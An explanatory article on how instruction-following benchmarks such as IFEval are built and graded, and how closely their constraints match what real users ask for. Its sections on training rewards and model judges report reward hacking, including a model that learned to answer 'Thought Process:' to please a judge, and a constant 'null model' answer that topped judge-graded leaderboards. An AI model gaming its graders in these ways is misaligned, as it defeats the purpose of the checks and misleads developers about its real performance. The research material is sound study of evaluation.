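# Code-Checked Instruction-Following Tests, Real User Instructions, and the Difficulty of Grading Open-Ended Ones

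## What an instruction contains and the three ways to grade an answer

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to do what a user asks, in the form the user asks for. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of test inputs given to every model and a method for grading the answers. In several widely used benchmarks, a short program grades the answers. A program can check some requests, such as a word limit, but not others, such as a tone that suits the audience. How well a published score predicts performance in everyday use therefore depends on what real instructions contain and on whether anyone can grade the parts that a program cannot.

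A user of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people try out language models, wrote this instruction: "write a 100 words summary explaining computer science, considering high school student". *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how an instruction divides into a request, which is the task the user wants done, and constraints, which are conditions on the answer. The request here is a summary that explains computer science. The constraints are that it should run to 100 words and suit a high school student.

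A program can count the words, but no short program can tell whether a sixteen-year-old would follow the explanation, so a person or a model has to read it and judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the code-checked test IFEval. It uses the term "verifiable instructions" for instructions like "write 450 to 500 words", where a simple deterministic program can check whether the answer complies. An instruction is open-ended if checking it takes judgment. The paper's example is "write with a funny tone", where the standard for passing is unclear even to a careful reader.

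Many instructions also contain context, which Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) define in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* as the background or input that the model needs for the task. If a user asks for a formal summary of a research paper in at most 150 words, the paper is the context, and the formal style and word limit are constraints. The computer science instruction has no context.

The line between request and constraint is partly a convention. Lior and colleagues used a language model to separate the two, and their prompt includes a worked example in which the instruction is to write a blog post answering eleven questions about toasters. The example treats writing a blog post about toasters as the request and turns the questions into eight constraints, but one could equally treat answering the questions as the request. The choice matters because the two parts are graded separately.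 Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, distinguish constraint satisfaction (whether the answer meets the stated conditions) from response quality (how well it fulfils the request). An answer can explain computer science very well but run to 300 words when 100 were requested, or it can have exactly 100 words and explain nothing.

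A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. The user may not write all of it, since a company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing directions that comes before the user's messages. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), an experiment on how people and models classify uses of the word "they", used a system prompt to tell the models to approach the task as experts on English pronouns and to infer nothing beyond what a text stated. A turn is one message in a conversation. The computer science instruction makes a single-turn test, with one prompt and one answer. A multi-turn test runs over several messages, and a constraint from the first message may still apply at the fifth.

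### Why developers want a cheap score they can repeat

Developers often change their models and prompts, and each change can break something that used to work. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without automated tests wait for complaints, fix one failure only to cause another, and can't tell a real decline from noise. Teams with such tests can try a change on hundreds of cases before release and assess a newly launched model in days rather than weeks.

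Models give different answers on different runs, so each prompt needs several trials. A suite of 500 prompts with three constraints each, run three times on four candidate versions, requires 18,000 verdicts. This is why a shorter developer guide from Anthropic recommends many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few that people grade carefully. It also advises developers to avoid human grading where they can.

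### People, programs and model judges

Developers check every other grader against people, who can grade anything that a reader can understand but are slow. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, an expert needed over an hour to compare one set of deliverables. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test built on freelance projects, took about 11 minutes for a pass-or-fail verdict and 17 for a comparison. Crowdworkers are faster but less careful. Those in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* earned £15 for roughly an hour's work on 48 items and chose the right label about 69% of the time, in part because some were not paying attention. That task was labelling pronouns, not grading AI answers, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found similar problems with crowdworkers, who agreed less with trained human coders than language models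 did and disagreed more among themselves on ambiguous texts. Experts also disagree with one another. Those in *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* agreed 94% of the time on pass or fail but only 57% on a three-way comparison, where chance alone would give 33%. Agreement seems to depend heavily on how narrow a question the grader has to answer.

Once written, programs cost almost nothing to run and return the same verdict every time. Their typical fault is to reject a correct answer in a form the programmer did not foresee. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the match, and a naive check fails an answer that any reader would pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, reports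 the same weakness in mathematics, where a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Programs can also pass wrong answers. The tests programmers write for computer code often let faulty code through because they try too few cases. Even counting words can require a decision the user never made. Lior and colleagues give the length limit in their example as both "100 words" and "around 100 words", and a program needs an exact range to decide whether an answer of 108 words fails.

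A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answer. Lior and colleagues show the judge the instruction, the answer and one constraint, ask whether the answer satisfies that constraint, and record a yes or a no. This method can grade answers to open-ended instructions that programs cannot, and its cost is much closer to a program's than to a person's. In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues had the same 982 constraints graded both ways. Each pool of human annotators cost $300, and their chosen model judge cost about $8. At those rates, the 18,000 verdicts above would cost about $5,500 by hand and $150 by model, and prices have fallen a great deal since.

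Model judges fail less predictably than programs. Gupta and Joshi find that they tend to accept too much, though with exceptions. Judges may also respond to irrelevant features, such as the order of two answers or an answer's length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the order effect had almost disappeared in five judges from 2026, but all five still showed a length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found hardly any length bias in 21 judges, but it used a single comparison task and cautions against generalizing from the result. The size of the length bias probably depends on the task and the method of measurement. Developers have to test a judge against human verdicts before relying on it.

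Whoever does the grading, the usual way to steady the verdicts is to break one large question into small ones. A criterion is a single yes-or-no question about an answer, derived from the instruction, and a rubric is the list of criteria for one prompt. The computer science instruction gives a rubric of two. In the illustration by Lior and colleagues the judge answers no on length and yes on suitability, and there are two common ways to turn that into a score. With $J_j$ as the verdict on criterion $j$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $N$ criteria,

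$$\text{share met} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j, \qquad \text{all met} = \prod_{j=1}^{N} J_j .$$

The first gives the answer 0.5 and the second gives it 0. Neither helps if the criteria are vague. Anthropic suggests that a test case is good when two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. Its shorter guide gives an example of a precise criterion, that the answer must mention a named company in its first sentence. A program could almost check this. Criteria such as whether a support agent showed empathy need a judge and are much harder to write precisely.

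### Measuring the grader

Developers test a judge by running it on answers for which they already have trusted verdicts. Accuracy, the share of verdicts the judge gets right, is misleading when most answers pass, as they often do. In the test set that Ferraz and colleagues built, for example, the answers satisfied 81.4% of the constraints.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers truly pass and 20 truly fail, and a judge marks every answer "pass" without reading it. Its accuracy is 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true passes and the accuracy on true failures. This judge scores 100% on the passes and 0% on the failures, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

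Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in another way. It compares the observed agreement between two graders, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that they would reach if each kept its overall pass rate but gave its verdicts at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here kappa compares the judge's verdicts with the trusted ones. The judge always gives a verdict of "pass", so it matches the trusted verdicts on the 80% of answers that pass. The observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.8, so kappa is 0.

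A second judge that does read the answers passes 68 of the 80 good ones and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones.

| | Always says "pass" | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on true passes | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy on true failures | 0% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Plain accuracy hardly separates a useful judge from a useless one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters when developers use a judge to compare models. If a model's true pass rate is $x$, and the judge passes a share $a$ of the good answers and a share $b$ of the bad ones, then the measured pass rate is $ax + b(1-x)$. The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by $a - b$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. If a judge passes 85% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, that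 factor is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6, so a true gap of ten points is measured as six. If a judge passes every answer, the factor is zero and every model scores 100%.

Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose judges. Kappa measures whether two graders agree, not whether they are correct, and it can fall towards zero when one kind of answer is rare, even if the judge grades that kind well. It is more useful when neither grader's verdicts are assumed to be correct. Ferraz and colleagues hired two pools of paid annotators, who reached a kappa of only 0.44 with each other on questions as narrow as whether one answer met one constraint, so human verdicts also need checking before they can serve as the standard for a judge.

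### The same checks as training rewards

The programs that grade models also help to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when its answer passes a program's check. In a widely used version, the model writes several answers to one prompt, the program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. They say the method appeals to researchers because the reward takes little computation and needs no human labels, and because many assumed it would be hard to game. Most of the early work dealt with mathematics and code. For instruction following, Yoon and colleagues describe a reward equal to the share of a prompt's constraints that the answer passes.

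That reward does not depend on the request. A hundred words about football would earn full marks on the length constraint of the computer science instruction, and so would the word "computer" repeated a hundred times. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. According to *IFDECORATOR* (2025), passing the checks normally goes along with doing the task, but a model under strong pressure to pass learns to exploit the checks, and passing then stops being a sign that it did the task.

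One response is to add a model judge to the code checks. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check constraints such as length and a model judge to check constraints such as style, and *IFDECORATOR* adds a separate model check on whether the answer fulfils what the user meant. The reward then covers more of the instruction, but the model being trained can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the judge favored phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

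## How code-checked tests work and what their scores are taken to show

Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval in November 2023, and some developers still report its scores three years later. Its prompts contain instructions that code can check. Each instruction must set only one condition, so "write two paragraphs and use no commas" counts as two instructions.

### Twenty-five types of instruction in 541 prompts

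Zhou and colleagues chose 25 types of instruction, which fall into nine groups. They thought each type was either easy to verify or common in real applications, so a type could be included just because a program could check it.

| Group | Types | What the answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | include given words; use a word a set number of times; avoid given words; use a letter a set number of times |
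| Length | 4 | have a set number of paragraphs, of words or of sentences; have a set number of paragraphs, one of which starts with a given word |
| Format | 6 | use bullet points; carry a title in double angle brackets; pick one of several fixed replies; highlight passages; label its sections; be in JSON, a data format |
| Added content | 2 | end with a postscript; contain placeholders in square brackets |
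| Letter case | 3 | use capitals only; use lower case only; limit or reach a number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | close with an exact phrase; sit inside double quotation marks |
| Combination | 2 | repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Language | 1 | be entirely in a named language |
| Punctuation | 1 | contain no commas |

Most types of instruction have a blank to fill in. For example, a word limit can be 150 or 487, and it can be a minimum, a maximum or an approximate target.

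Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with the simplest way to turn this list into a test, which would be to attach a few instructions at random to a base request such as "write an essay." Random instructions can contradict each other, as when one requires five paragraphs and another fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit had the same wording, nobody could tell whether a model could follow word limits in general or only when they were worded that way.

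They therefore built the prompts in four steps. First, they attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to the end of each base request. Then they used a language model, given a few worked examples, to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They used a model in the same way to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they read and edited the rephrased prompts one by one.

This produced 541 prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which uses all of them to compare training methods, counts 834 verifiable instructions, or about 1.5 per prompt.

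The prompts vary in difficulty. One is for a cover letter that uses the word "the" at most once, which most people would find hard to write. Another is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The sample answer gives a name, a place and a year in about ten words, so the limit hardly matters, and the program does not check whether the name is right. Some prompts also include open-ended constraints that nobody scores. In one, the model has to explain to teenagers how to get a satellite timestamp on an Android phone, in at least four sentences and with the letter "n" at least three times. The program counts the sentences and n's but does not check whether the explanation suits teenagers.

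### The strict and loose checks

Suppose a prompt is to explain computer science to a high school student in at most 100 words, with no commas, and a model answers in three lines:

Computer science is the study of how to solve problems with computers. It covers writing programs, storing data and keeping information safe. Many people use it to build games and apps.

The answer passes the word-count check with 31 words but fails the comma check because it has a comma after "programs". Its instruction-level score is one out of two, or 50%. Its prompt-level score is 0, because a prompt counts as passed only if the answer meets every instruction in it.

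For the whole test, let $v_{ij}$ be the verdict on instruction $j$ of prompt $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $n_i$ the number of instructions in that prompt and $P$ the number of prompts. Then

$$\text{prompt level} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} v_{ij}, \qquad \text{instruction level} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i} n_i}.$$

The instruction-level score pools all 834 instructions, so a prompt with three instructions has three times the weight of a prompt with one. The prompt-level score is usually lower. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each check, it will pass all three checks in a prompt only 73% of the time.

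These formulas give the strict scores, which depend on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose scores, the program also tries cleaned-up versions of the answer. There are three ways of cleaning: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line (in case it is an opener such as "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (in case it is something like "Hope it helps."). The program applies each of these alone, in every pair and all together, which with the untouched answer makes eight versions. With $T_1, \dots, T_8$ as the eight transformations and $v(y, c)$ as the strict verdict on answer $y$ and instruction $c$,

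$$v_{\text{loose}}(y, c) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v\big(T_t(y), c\big).$$

An answer passes loose scoring if any of its eight versions passes. One of the eight is the unchanged answer, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one. Loose scoring does not help the computer science answer, because its comma is in the middle line, which no transformation removes.

The loose check does help with the email that must end "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds the sentence, the strict check fails the answer, but the loose check passes it because one of the eight versions has no asterisks and so matches the phrase.

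The same leniency can pass answers that ought to fail. One IFEval prompt calls for an advertisement for a digital photo frame in at most 150 words. Suppose the model writes a 12-word headline followed by 145 words of copy. The total of 157 words breaks the limit, but the loose check passes the answer because it meets the limit without its first line, although the headline is plainly part of the advertisement. Zhou and colleagues point out this weakness with word counts and present the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

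Under their definition, the program looks for a passing version separately for each instruction, so an answer can pass a whole prompt even if no single version of it meets all the instructions. If the photo frame prompt also required a title in double angle brackets, the untouched answer could meet the title requirement and the version without the title could meet the word count.

It can also be hard to say which verdict is right. If a prompt rules out commas in the entire response and the model opens with "Sure, here it is:", the strict check fails the answer because of the comma in the opener, and the loose check may pass it. A user who wants to paste the text somewhere will probably not mind the opener, but a user who feeds the answer straight into other software might.

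### Why researchers choose code checks

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval to avoid the cost and inconsistency of human grading and the errors of model judges. Checking answers with code adds almost nothing to the cost of generating them.

Code-checked scores also stay comparable over the years, whereas replacing a model judge can change the verdicts on the same answers. Developers can break them down by type of instruction to see whether a model struggles with word counts or with closing phrases.

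Code-checked tests are also used to avoid the biases of model judges. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models only on text published up to a given date, so that economists could use them to test forecasts without leaking information from after that date. An earlier model of this kind had been tested for instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a model judge picks the better of two answers. Kelly and colleagues used IFEval instead because judges have known biases, including a preference for their own outputs.

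Kelly and colleagues also cite a more alarming result from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, in which Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that returns the same fixed text to every instruction. Zheng's team submitted it to three popular benchmarks that use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, and compared its results with the best that real models had achieved by October 2024.

| Benchmark | Instructions | Constant answer | Best real model |
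|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% verified, 78.5% among community entries |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A human reader would never have preferred the constant answer, because it did not respond to any instruction. Zheng and colleagues also assumed that a cheater could not see the test instructions, so keeping the test set private would not have stopped the attack.

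The result is limited evidence against model judges. Achieving it took deliberate engineering, since answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge was a model from 2023, and the three benchmarks normally agree well with human votes. Zheng and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly a proof of concept. They showed that a dishonest developer could have topped these leaderboards, but not that the rankings of honest entries were wrong.

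A model that gave the same answer to every prompt could not get a top score on IFEval, because some prompts require all capitals, others all lower case, and others an answer entirely in Tamil or Kannada. It could still pass some prompts, such as those where the code checks only for commas. Yoon and colleagues found that real models also sometimes pass code checks with answers that say almost nothing.

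Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions are completely verifiable and that there will always be edge cases. They list a greater number and variety of instructions as one improvement still to make, and plan to change the prompts "to make them more related to real-world applications". In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also strongly preferred prompts with automatic checks, because these checks are fast and reliable, but noted the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness.

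### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's model at the time. They caution that the two are not directly comparable because they differ so much in size. The last two rows of the table below are averages of their four figures.

| Score (%) | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Instruction level, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
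| Prompt level, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Instruction level, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |
| Average of the two strict scores | 80.23 | 49.42 |
| Average of all four | 81.28 | 51.22 |

GPT-4 met every instruction in 416 of the 541 prompts, and loose scoring added 13 more. For PaLM 2 S loose scoring added 21.

Evaluators disagree on which figure to call "the IFEval score". EvalScope, a software package for testing models, treats the strict prompt-level score as the main one. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averages the two strict scores. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test on a UK government site, averages all four scores. The same answers from PaLM 2 S would score 43%, 49% or 51% under these three conventions. Averaging raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's, so the choice of convention also changes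 the apparent gap between them.

Whichever figure one uses, newer models have surpassed the scores from 2023. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a device, that scores 75.6, not far below GPT-4's results in 2023. The text model announced in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) has 1.7 billion parameters and fits in about one gigabyte when compressed. LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a web page that collects published scores, lists it at 96.66. The same page lists Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model at 96.5 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters, at 92.4.

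These numbers do not show that Liquid AI's small model follows instructions better than LG's very large one, because the developers ran the test themselves, with different settings. Sarvam reports strict prompt-level accuracy, averaged over four runs. For an earlier small model, a Liquid AI model card on Ollama gives the average of the test's four accuracy measures. If the company did the same for LFM3, its 96.66 is on a more lenient measure than Sarvam's 96.5. Chance could also explain most of the gaps at the top of the list, since a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way if the 541 prompts are treated as a random sample.

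*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) compares 66 models on four benchmarks under more uniform conditions and gives a similar picture. IFEval scores run from 56.7% to 95.1%, the narrowest range of the four, while scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, run from 16.8% to 80.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models in the group, scored highest on GPQA, but the top model on IFEval was Grok-3 Mini, which is smaller and older. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it stops separating strong models from weaker ones in this way. A model at 96.5% on IFEval fails only about 19 prompts, and some of those failures may be edge cases that the checking program grades wrongly.

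The FlagEval team's automatically checked text problems covered puzzles and college questions as well as instructions. After Gemini 3 Pro solved most of them, the updated *FlagEval Findings Report* described the team as "very pessimistic" about the remaining value of such tests at a reasonable cost, and the team stopped updating the text part.

IFEval still separates small models, with scores from 45.3 to 77.8 among the models of about a billion parameters or fewer in *IronLLM*. This probably explains much of who still reports the test. The developers that LLM Reference names in its top 25 include Liquid AI, Sarvam, LG, iFLYTEK, Alibaba and ByteDance, nearly all with models that anyone can download. It attributes none of those entries to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though several entries have no named source. Researchers also use IFEval to check whether a new training method has damaged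 a model. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, for example, the preferred method scored 2.2 points higher than ordinary training, a difference of 12 prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* includes IFEval, but the framework is now in maintenance mode. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and several reports on frontier models now use only IFBench to score instruction following. IFBench is a newer test with different constraints, but it is also checked by code.

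### From a score to a claim about users

Suppose a model scores 96.5% on strict prompt-level accuracy. On a narrow reading, it reliably meets 25 kinds of condition in prompts like these 541. For a developer whose product depends on word limits and valid JSON, that may be all that matters. But a score under the heading "instruction following" invites a much broader reading, that the model follows its users' instructions. To get from the number to that claim, one needs three premises:

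1. The tested instructions resemble the instructions that users give.
2. Skill on the tested instructions carries over to other instructions.
3. Meeting the constraints amounts to a good answer.

How closely a test resembles real use depends partly on which constraints users set and how often. IFEval gives a prompt the same weight whether its constraint is a word limit or a ban on commas, so its average describes real use only if users set a similar mix of constraints. Resemblance also depends on how users phrase constraints, how many they combine, and whether they set them all in one message. Researchers can settle much of this by examining records of real conversations.

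The premise that skill carries over concerns instructions outside IFEval's 25 types. A program could check some of these, such as the constraints in IFBench, but not others, such as a request for a certain tone or audience. The premise would be unnecessary if users asked only for things on IFEval's list. If skill at following instructions were completely general, it would hardly matter whether the tested instructions resembled real ones. The less the tested instructions resemble real ones, the more the claim depends on skill carrying over.

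The premise about good answers is separate because it concerns the request rather than the constraints. A model could meet every constraint users set, including those no program can check, and still explain computer science badly.

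## Whether the tested instructions resemble what users ask

Test designers can start from constraints that a program can check, as Zhou and colleagues did with IFEval, or from what users have written. In the second approach, researchers extract constraints from records of real conversations and then look for a way to grade them. Lior and colleagues call these approaches bottom-up and top-down. They argue that the bottom-up approach gives researchers more control but may favor rudimentary constraints. The top-down approach captures more of what people want, but the data are noisy, and the models that extract and grade the constraints make mistakes.

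IFBench, the newer code-checked test, takes most of its base requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and adds constraints that code can check. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists all 58 types of constraint. Some are ordinary, such as a minimum and maximum word count. Others require a Japanese word at a set interval, such as every third or fifth word, or require each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Probably few of the people who wrote the requests would ask for answers in that form.

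Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar mismatch before ChatGPT existed. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, they compared public language datasets with prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's service. The public datasets leaned towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. People also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained on FLAN, one of the public collections, 78% of the time. InstructGPT was also trained on human preferences, so the choice of tasks was not the only difference. These figures cover kinds of request, and a comparison of constraints came two years later.

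### How many of users' constraints are on IFEval's list

Ferraz and colleagues built a test called RealInstruct from the opening messages of conversations that users shared publicly. Its test set has 302 instructions. GPT-4 divided each one into a task and constraints. The researchers then reviewed every division by hand and corrected 42.4% of them. This produced 1,055 constraints, an average of 3.5 per instruction, compared with about 1.5 in IFEval.

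Only 6.3% of these constraints matched any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of the types never came up. Ferraz and colleagues do not give their rule for deciding what counted as a match. They report how the constraints divide into 22 groups, which they drew up by hand. The table shows the larger groups.

| Group | Constraints | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 304 | 28.8% | divide the story into parts to maintain suspense |
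| Include something | 278 | 26.4% | present both sides of the argument |
| Do something for each item | 68 | 6.4% | recommend three dishes for each restaurant |
| Tone or writing style | 62 | 5.9% | write as Taylor Swift would |
| Leave something out | 56 | 5.3% | use no hashtags |
| Include details | 47 | 4.5% | make explanations detailed but easy to follow |
| Formatting | 39 | 3.7% | answer in JSON |
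| Number of items | 34 | 3.2% | produce ten slides |
| Number of words | 28 | 2.7% | write 100 to 150 words |
| Target audience | 25 | 2.4% | suit a five-year-old |
| Role | 25 | 2.4% | answer as a pregnancy health expert |
| Smaller groups | 89 | 8.4% | write in Canadian English |

More than half of the constraints are in the top two rows, and most of those concern content. A program can check whether an essay contains a particular word, but not whether it gives both sides of an argument.

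Still, programs could check more than 6.3% of what these users asked for. Formatting, the number of items and the number of words account for 101 constraints, and two small groups, on forbidden words and repeated phrases, add four, for a total of 105, or about 10%. Programs could also check some of the constraints in the content groups. One user wanted a mean, funny holiday post for Twitter that made fun of humanity and had no hashtags, which a single line of code can check. All four models whose responses Ferraz and colleagues show, including GPT-4, used hashtags anyway. A few of the 105 would be awkward to check, though, so 10% is a rough figure.

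The result also depends on how finely one divides an instruction. The worked example divided the toaster blog post into eight constraints, but the same post has ten in RealInstruct. All ten concern content, so this one request counts as much as ten requests from users who each set a word limit. Counting by instruction rather than by constraint gives IFEval a better result. The 6.3% is about 66 constraints, and if each belongs to a different instruction, 22% of the instructions contain something on IFEval's list. The true figure is probably lower, since some users set several such constraints at once.

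Ferraz and colleagues also estimate that 30% of real requests contain constraints. They first used a small open model, Mistral 7B, to check the English requests that did not involve code, and it marked 44% of them as containing constraints. They then reviewed a subset by hand and found constraints in 30%. But their guidelines for reviewers describe the subset as instructions that the model had already marked. If so, the share among all requests would be closer to 13% (0.44 × 0.30), plus whatever the model missed. Reviewers also had to reject requests for unrelated reasons, such as personal information or dependence on earlier messages, so the 30% may be too low. Under all three estimates, most of these requests had no constraints, so a test of constraint satisfaction would not apply to them.

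### Eight types of constraint from Chatbot Arena

Lior and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 7,523 requests from Chatbot Arena and 24,731 distinct constraints. They defined eight types of constraint, drawing on the most frequent words in the constraints and on earlier lists. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then assigned each constraint to one type. The examples below come from the dataset and from the researchers' directions to DeepSeek-V3.

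| Type | Examples | Could a short program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | mention the puppy's black spots; do not name a competitor's brand | if it concerns exact words |
| Focus or emphasis | concentrate on the economic impact of a policy | no |
| Ensure quality | give accurate, up-to-date information | no |
| Persona and role | act as a yoga coach | no |
| Style and tone | keep an email formal and professional | no |
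| Format and structure | use a table; number the steps | usually |
| Length | write a poem of 16 lines; stay under 150 words | usually |
| Editing | change 75% of the words; preserve the meaning | occasionally |

Include-or-avoid and focus-or-emphasis constraints are the most common, and editing constraints are the rarest. This agrees with RealInstruct, where content constraints were also the most common. Format and length constraints, which programs handle best, are each less common than the top two types.

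The boundaries between types are loose. DeepSeek-V3 put "Keep the literature review concise and academic" under length, although no program could check it, and put an instruction to point out a yoga student's mistakes under editing. RealInstruct also mixes exact and vague limits on length, with 28 constraints on the number of words and eight vague ones, such as keeping an email as brief as possible.

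A constraint can be easy to check by program and still be unsuitable for a test like IFEval. One user in the dataset asked for a study plan covering four semesters, with exactly four courses in each, taken from a fixed list, with no course repeated and every prerequisite in the right order. A program could check all of this, but somebody would have to write it for that one prompt. Zhou and colleagues needed constraint types that they could reuse across hundreds of prompts by changing a number or a keyword. That requirement excludes many objective constraints.

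### The claim of "almost no overlap"

Surge AI (2025), a data vendor, goes much further than either group of researchers, claiming that the instructions people give and the instructions a Python program can verify have "almost no overlap". Its example is a prompt in IFEval's style for a research proposal on how language evolves, in at least 250 words, without commas or the letter "c". The ban on "c" rules out "communication", "change", "lexical" and "syntactic", so a model would have to write a worse proposal to pass.

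Surge gives no data for the claim and has a commercial interest in it, since it worked with Meta on AdvancedIF, a rival test that grades answers with rubrics. One of Surge's own examples from AdvancedIF also counts against the claim. Under its system prompt, a fitness assistant must put safety first, sound encouraging and refuse to give diagnoses. The assistant must also use no more than two emojis per response, no exclamation points and no Markdown (the symbols that mark bold text and headings). A short program could check the last three rules.

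The claim is too strong as a statement about everything a program can verify. The 6.3% from RealInstruct would come close to supporting it if it were only about IFEval's 25 instruction types. Scale AI, another vendor with its own test, criticizes IFEval more modestly, saying that the need for automatic checks limits the situations it can cover.

Plenty of other evidence shows that people set lengths and formats. If RealInstruct's 28 word counts all come from different instructions, about one instruction in eleven has one. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, extracts constraints from users' prompts, and one of its four categories is number limits, such as a 500-word essay. In *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew up ten categories from Chinese online logs and language tasks, including numerical constraints and format. They deliberately balanced the categories, so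 their test cannot show how often Chinese users ask for each. Even exact word counts come up in practice, in form fields and user interface text, according to *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026).

The overlap is probably larger when the instructions come from a developer. Software that parses a model's answer may fail on malformed JSON that a person would hardly notice. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tests models on instructions for agents, includes JSON, XML and Markdown among its formatting constraints. Unlike RealInstruct and WildIFEval, it also has a category for limits on the tools a model may use, such as allowing only Python's built-in functions. A program could check some of these limits too, but it would need to examine the agent's actions as well as the text of its answer.

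### Which constraints models fail

Length is worth testing because models have struggled with it, as well as because of how often users ask for it. Lior and colleagues ran 14 models from 2024 on their dataset, and length was the type of instruction the models failed most. Format and structure came next, while focus and emphasis were among the easiest. The researchers also read through examples that most models had failed, and the majority involved length. IFEval tests both length and format, which users do ask for and these models handled badly.

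The ranking may also reflect how the answers were graded. A judge can clearly fail a 170-word answer for exceeding a 150-word limit, but almost any sensible answer about a new policy can be said to emphasize its economic impact. If model judges tend to be too lenient, they are probably most lenient on vague constraints, which would make those constraints look easy. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, and it may also have miscounted words in some of them. The results show that models had trouble with length, but they are weaker evidence that models were good at emphasis.

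The table compares the difficulty of RealInstruct and IFEval. It gives the share of constraints that each of two models met, and the share of prompts on which each met every constraint. The IFEval figures for GPT-4 are its loose scores.

| | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, constraints met | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| Mistral 7B, constraints met | 88.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4, prompts fully met | 78.8% | 79.3% |
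| Mistral 7B, prompts fully met | 76.8% | 60.1% |

Individual user constraints in RealInstruct were easier for both models than those in IFEval, which fits the researchers' view that artificial constraints are sometimes artificially difficult. But RealInstruct has more than twice as many constraints per prompt, so GPT-4's scores on whole prompts are nearly the same on both tests.

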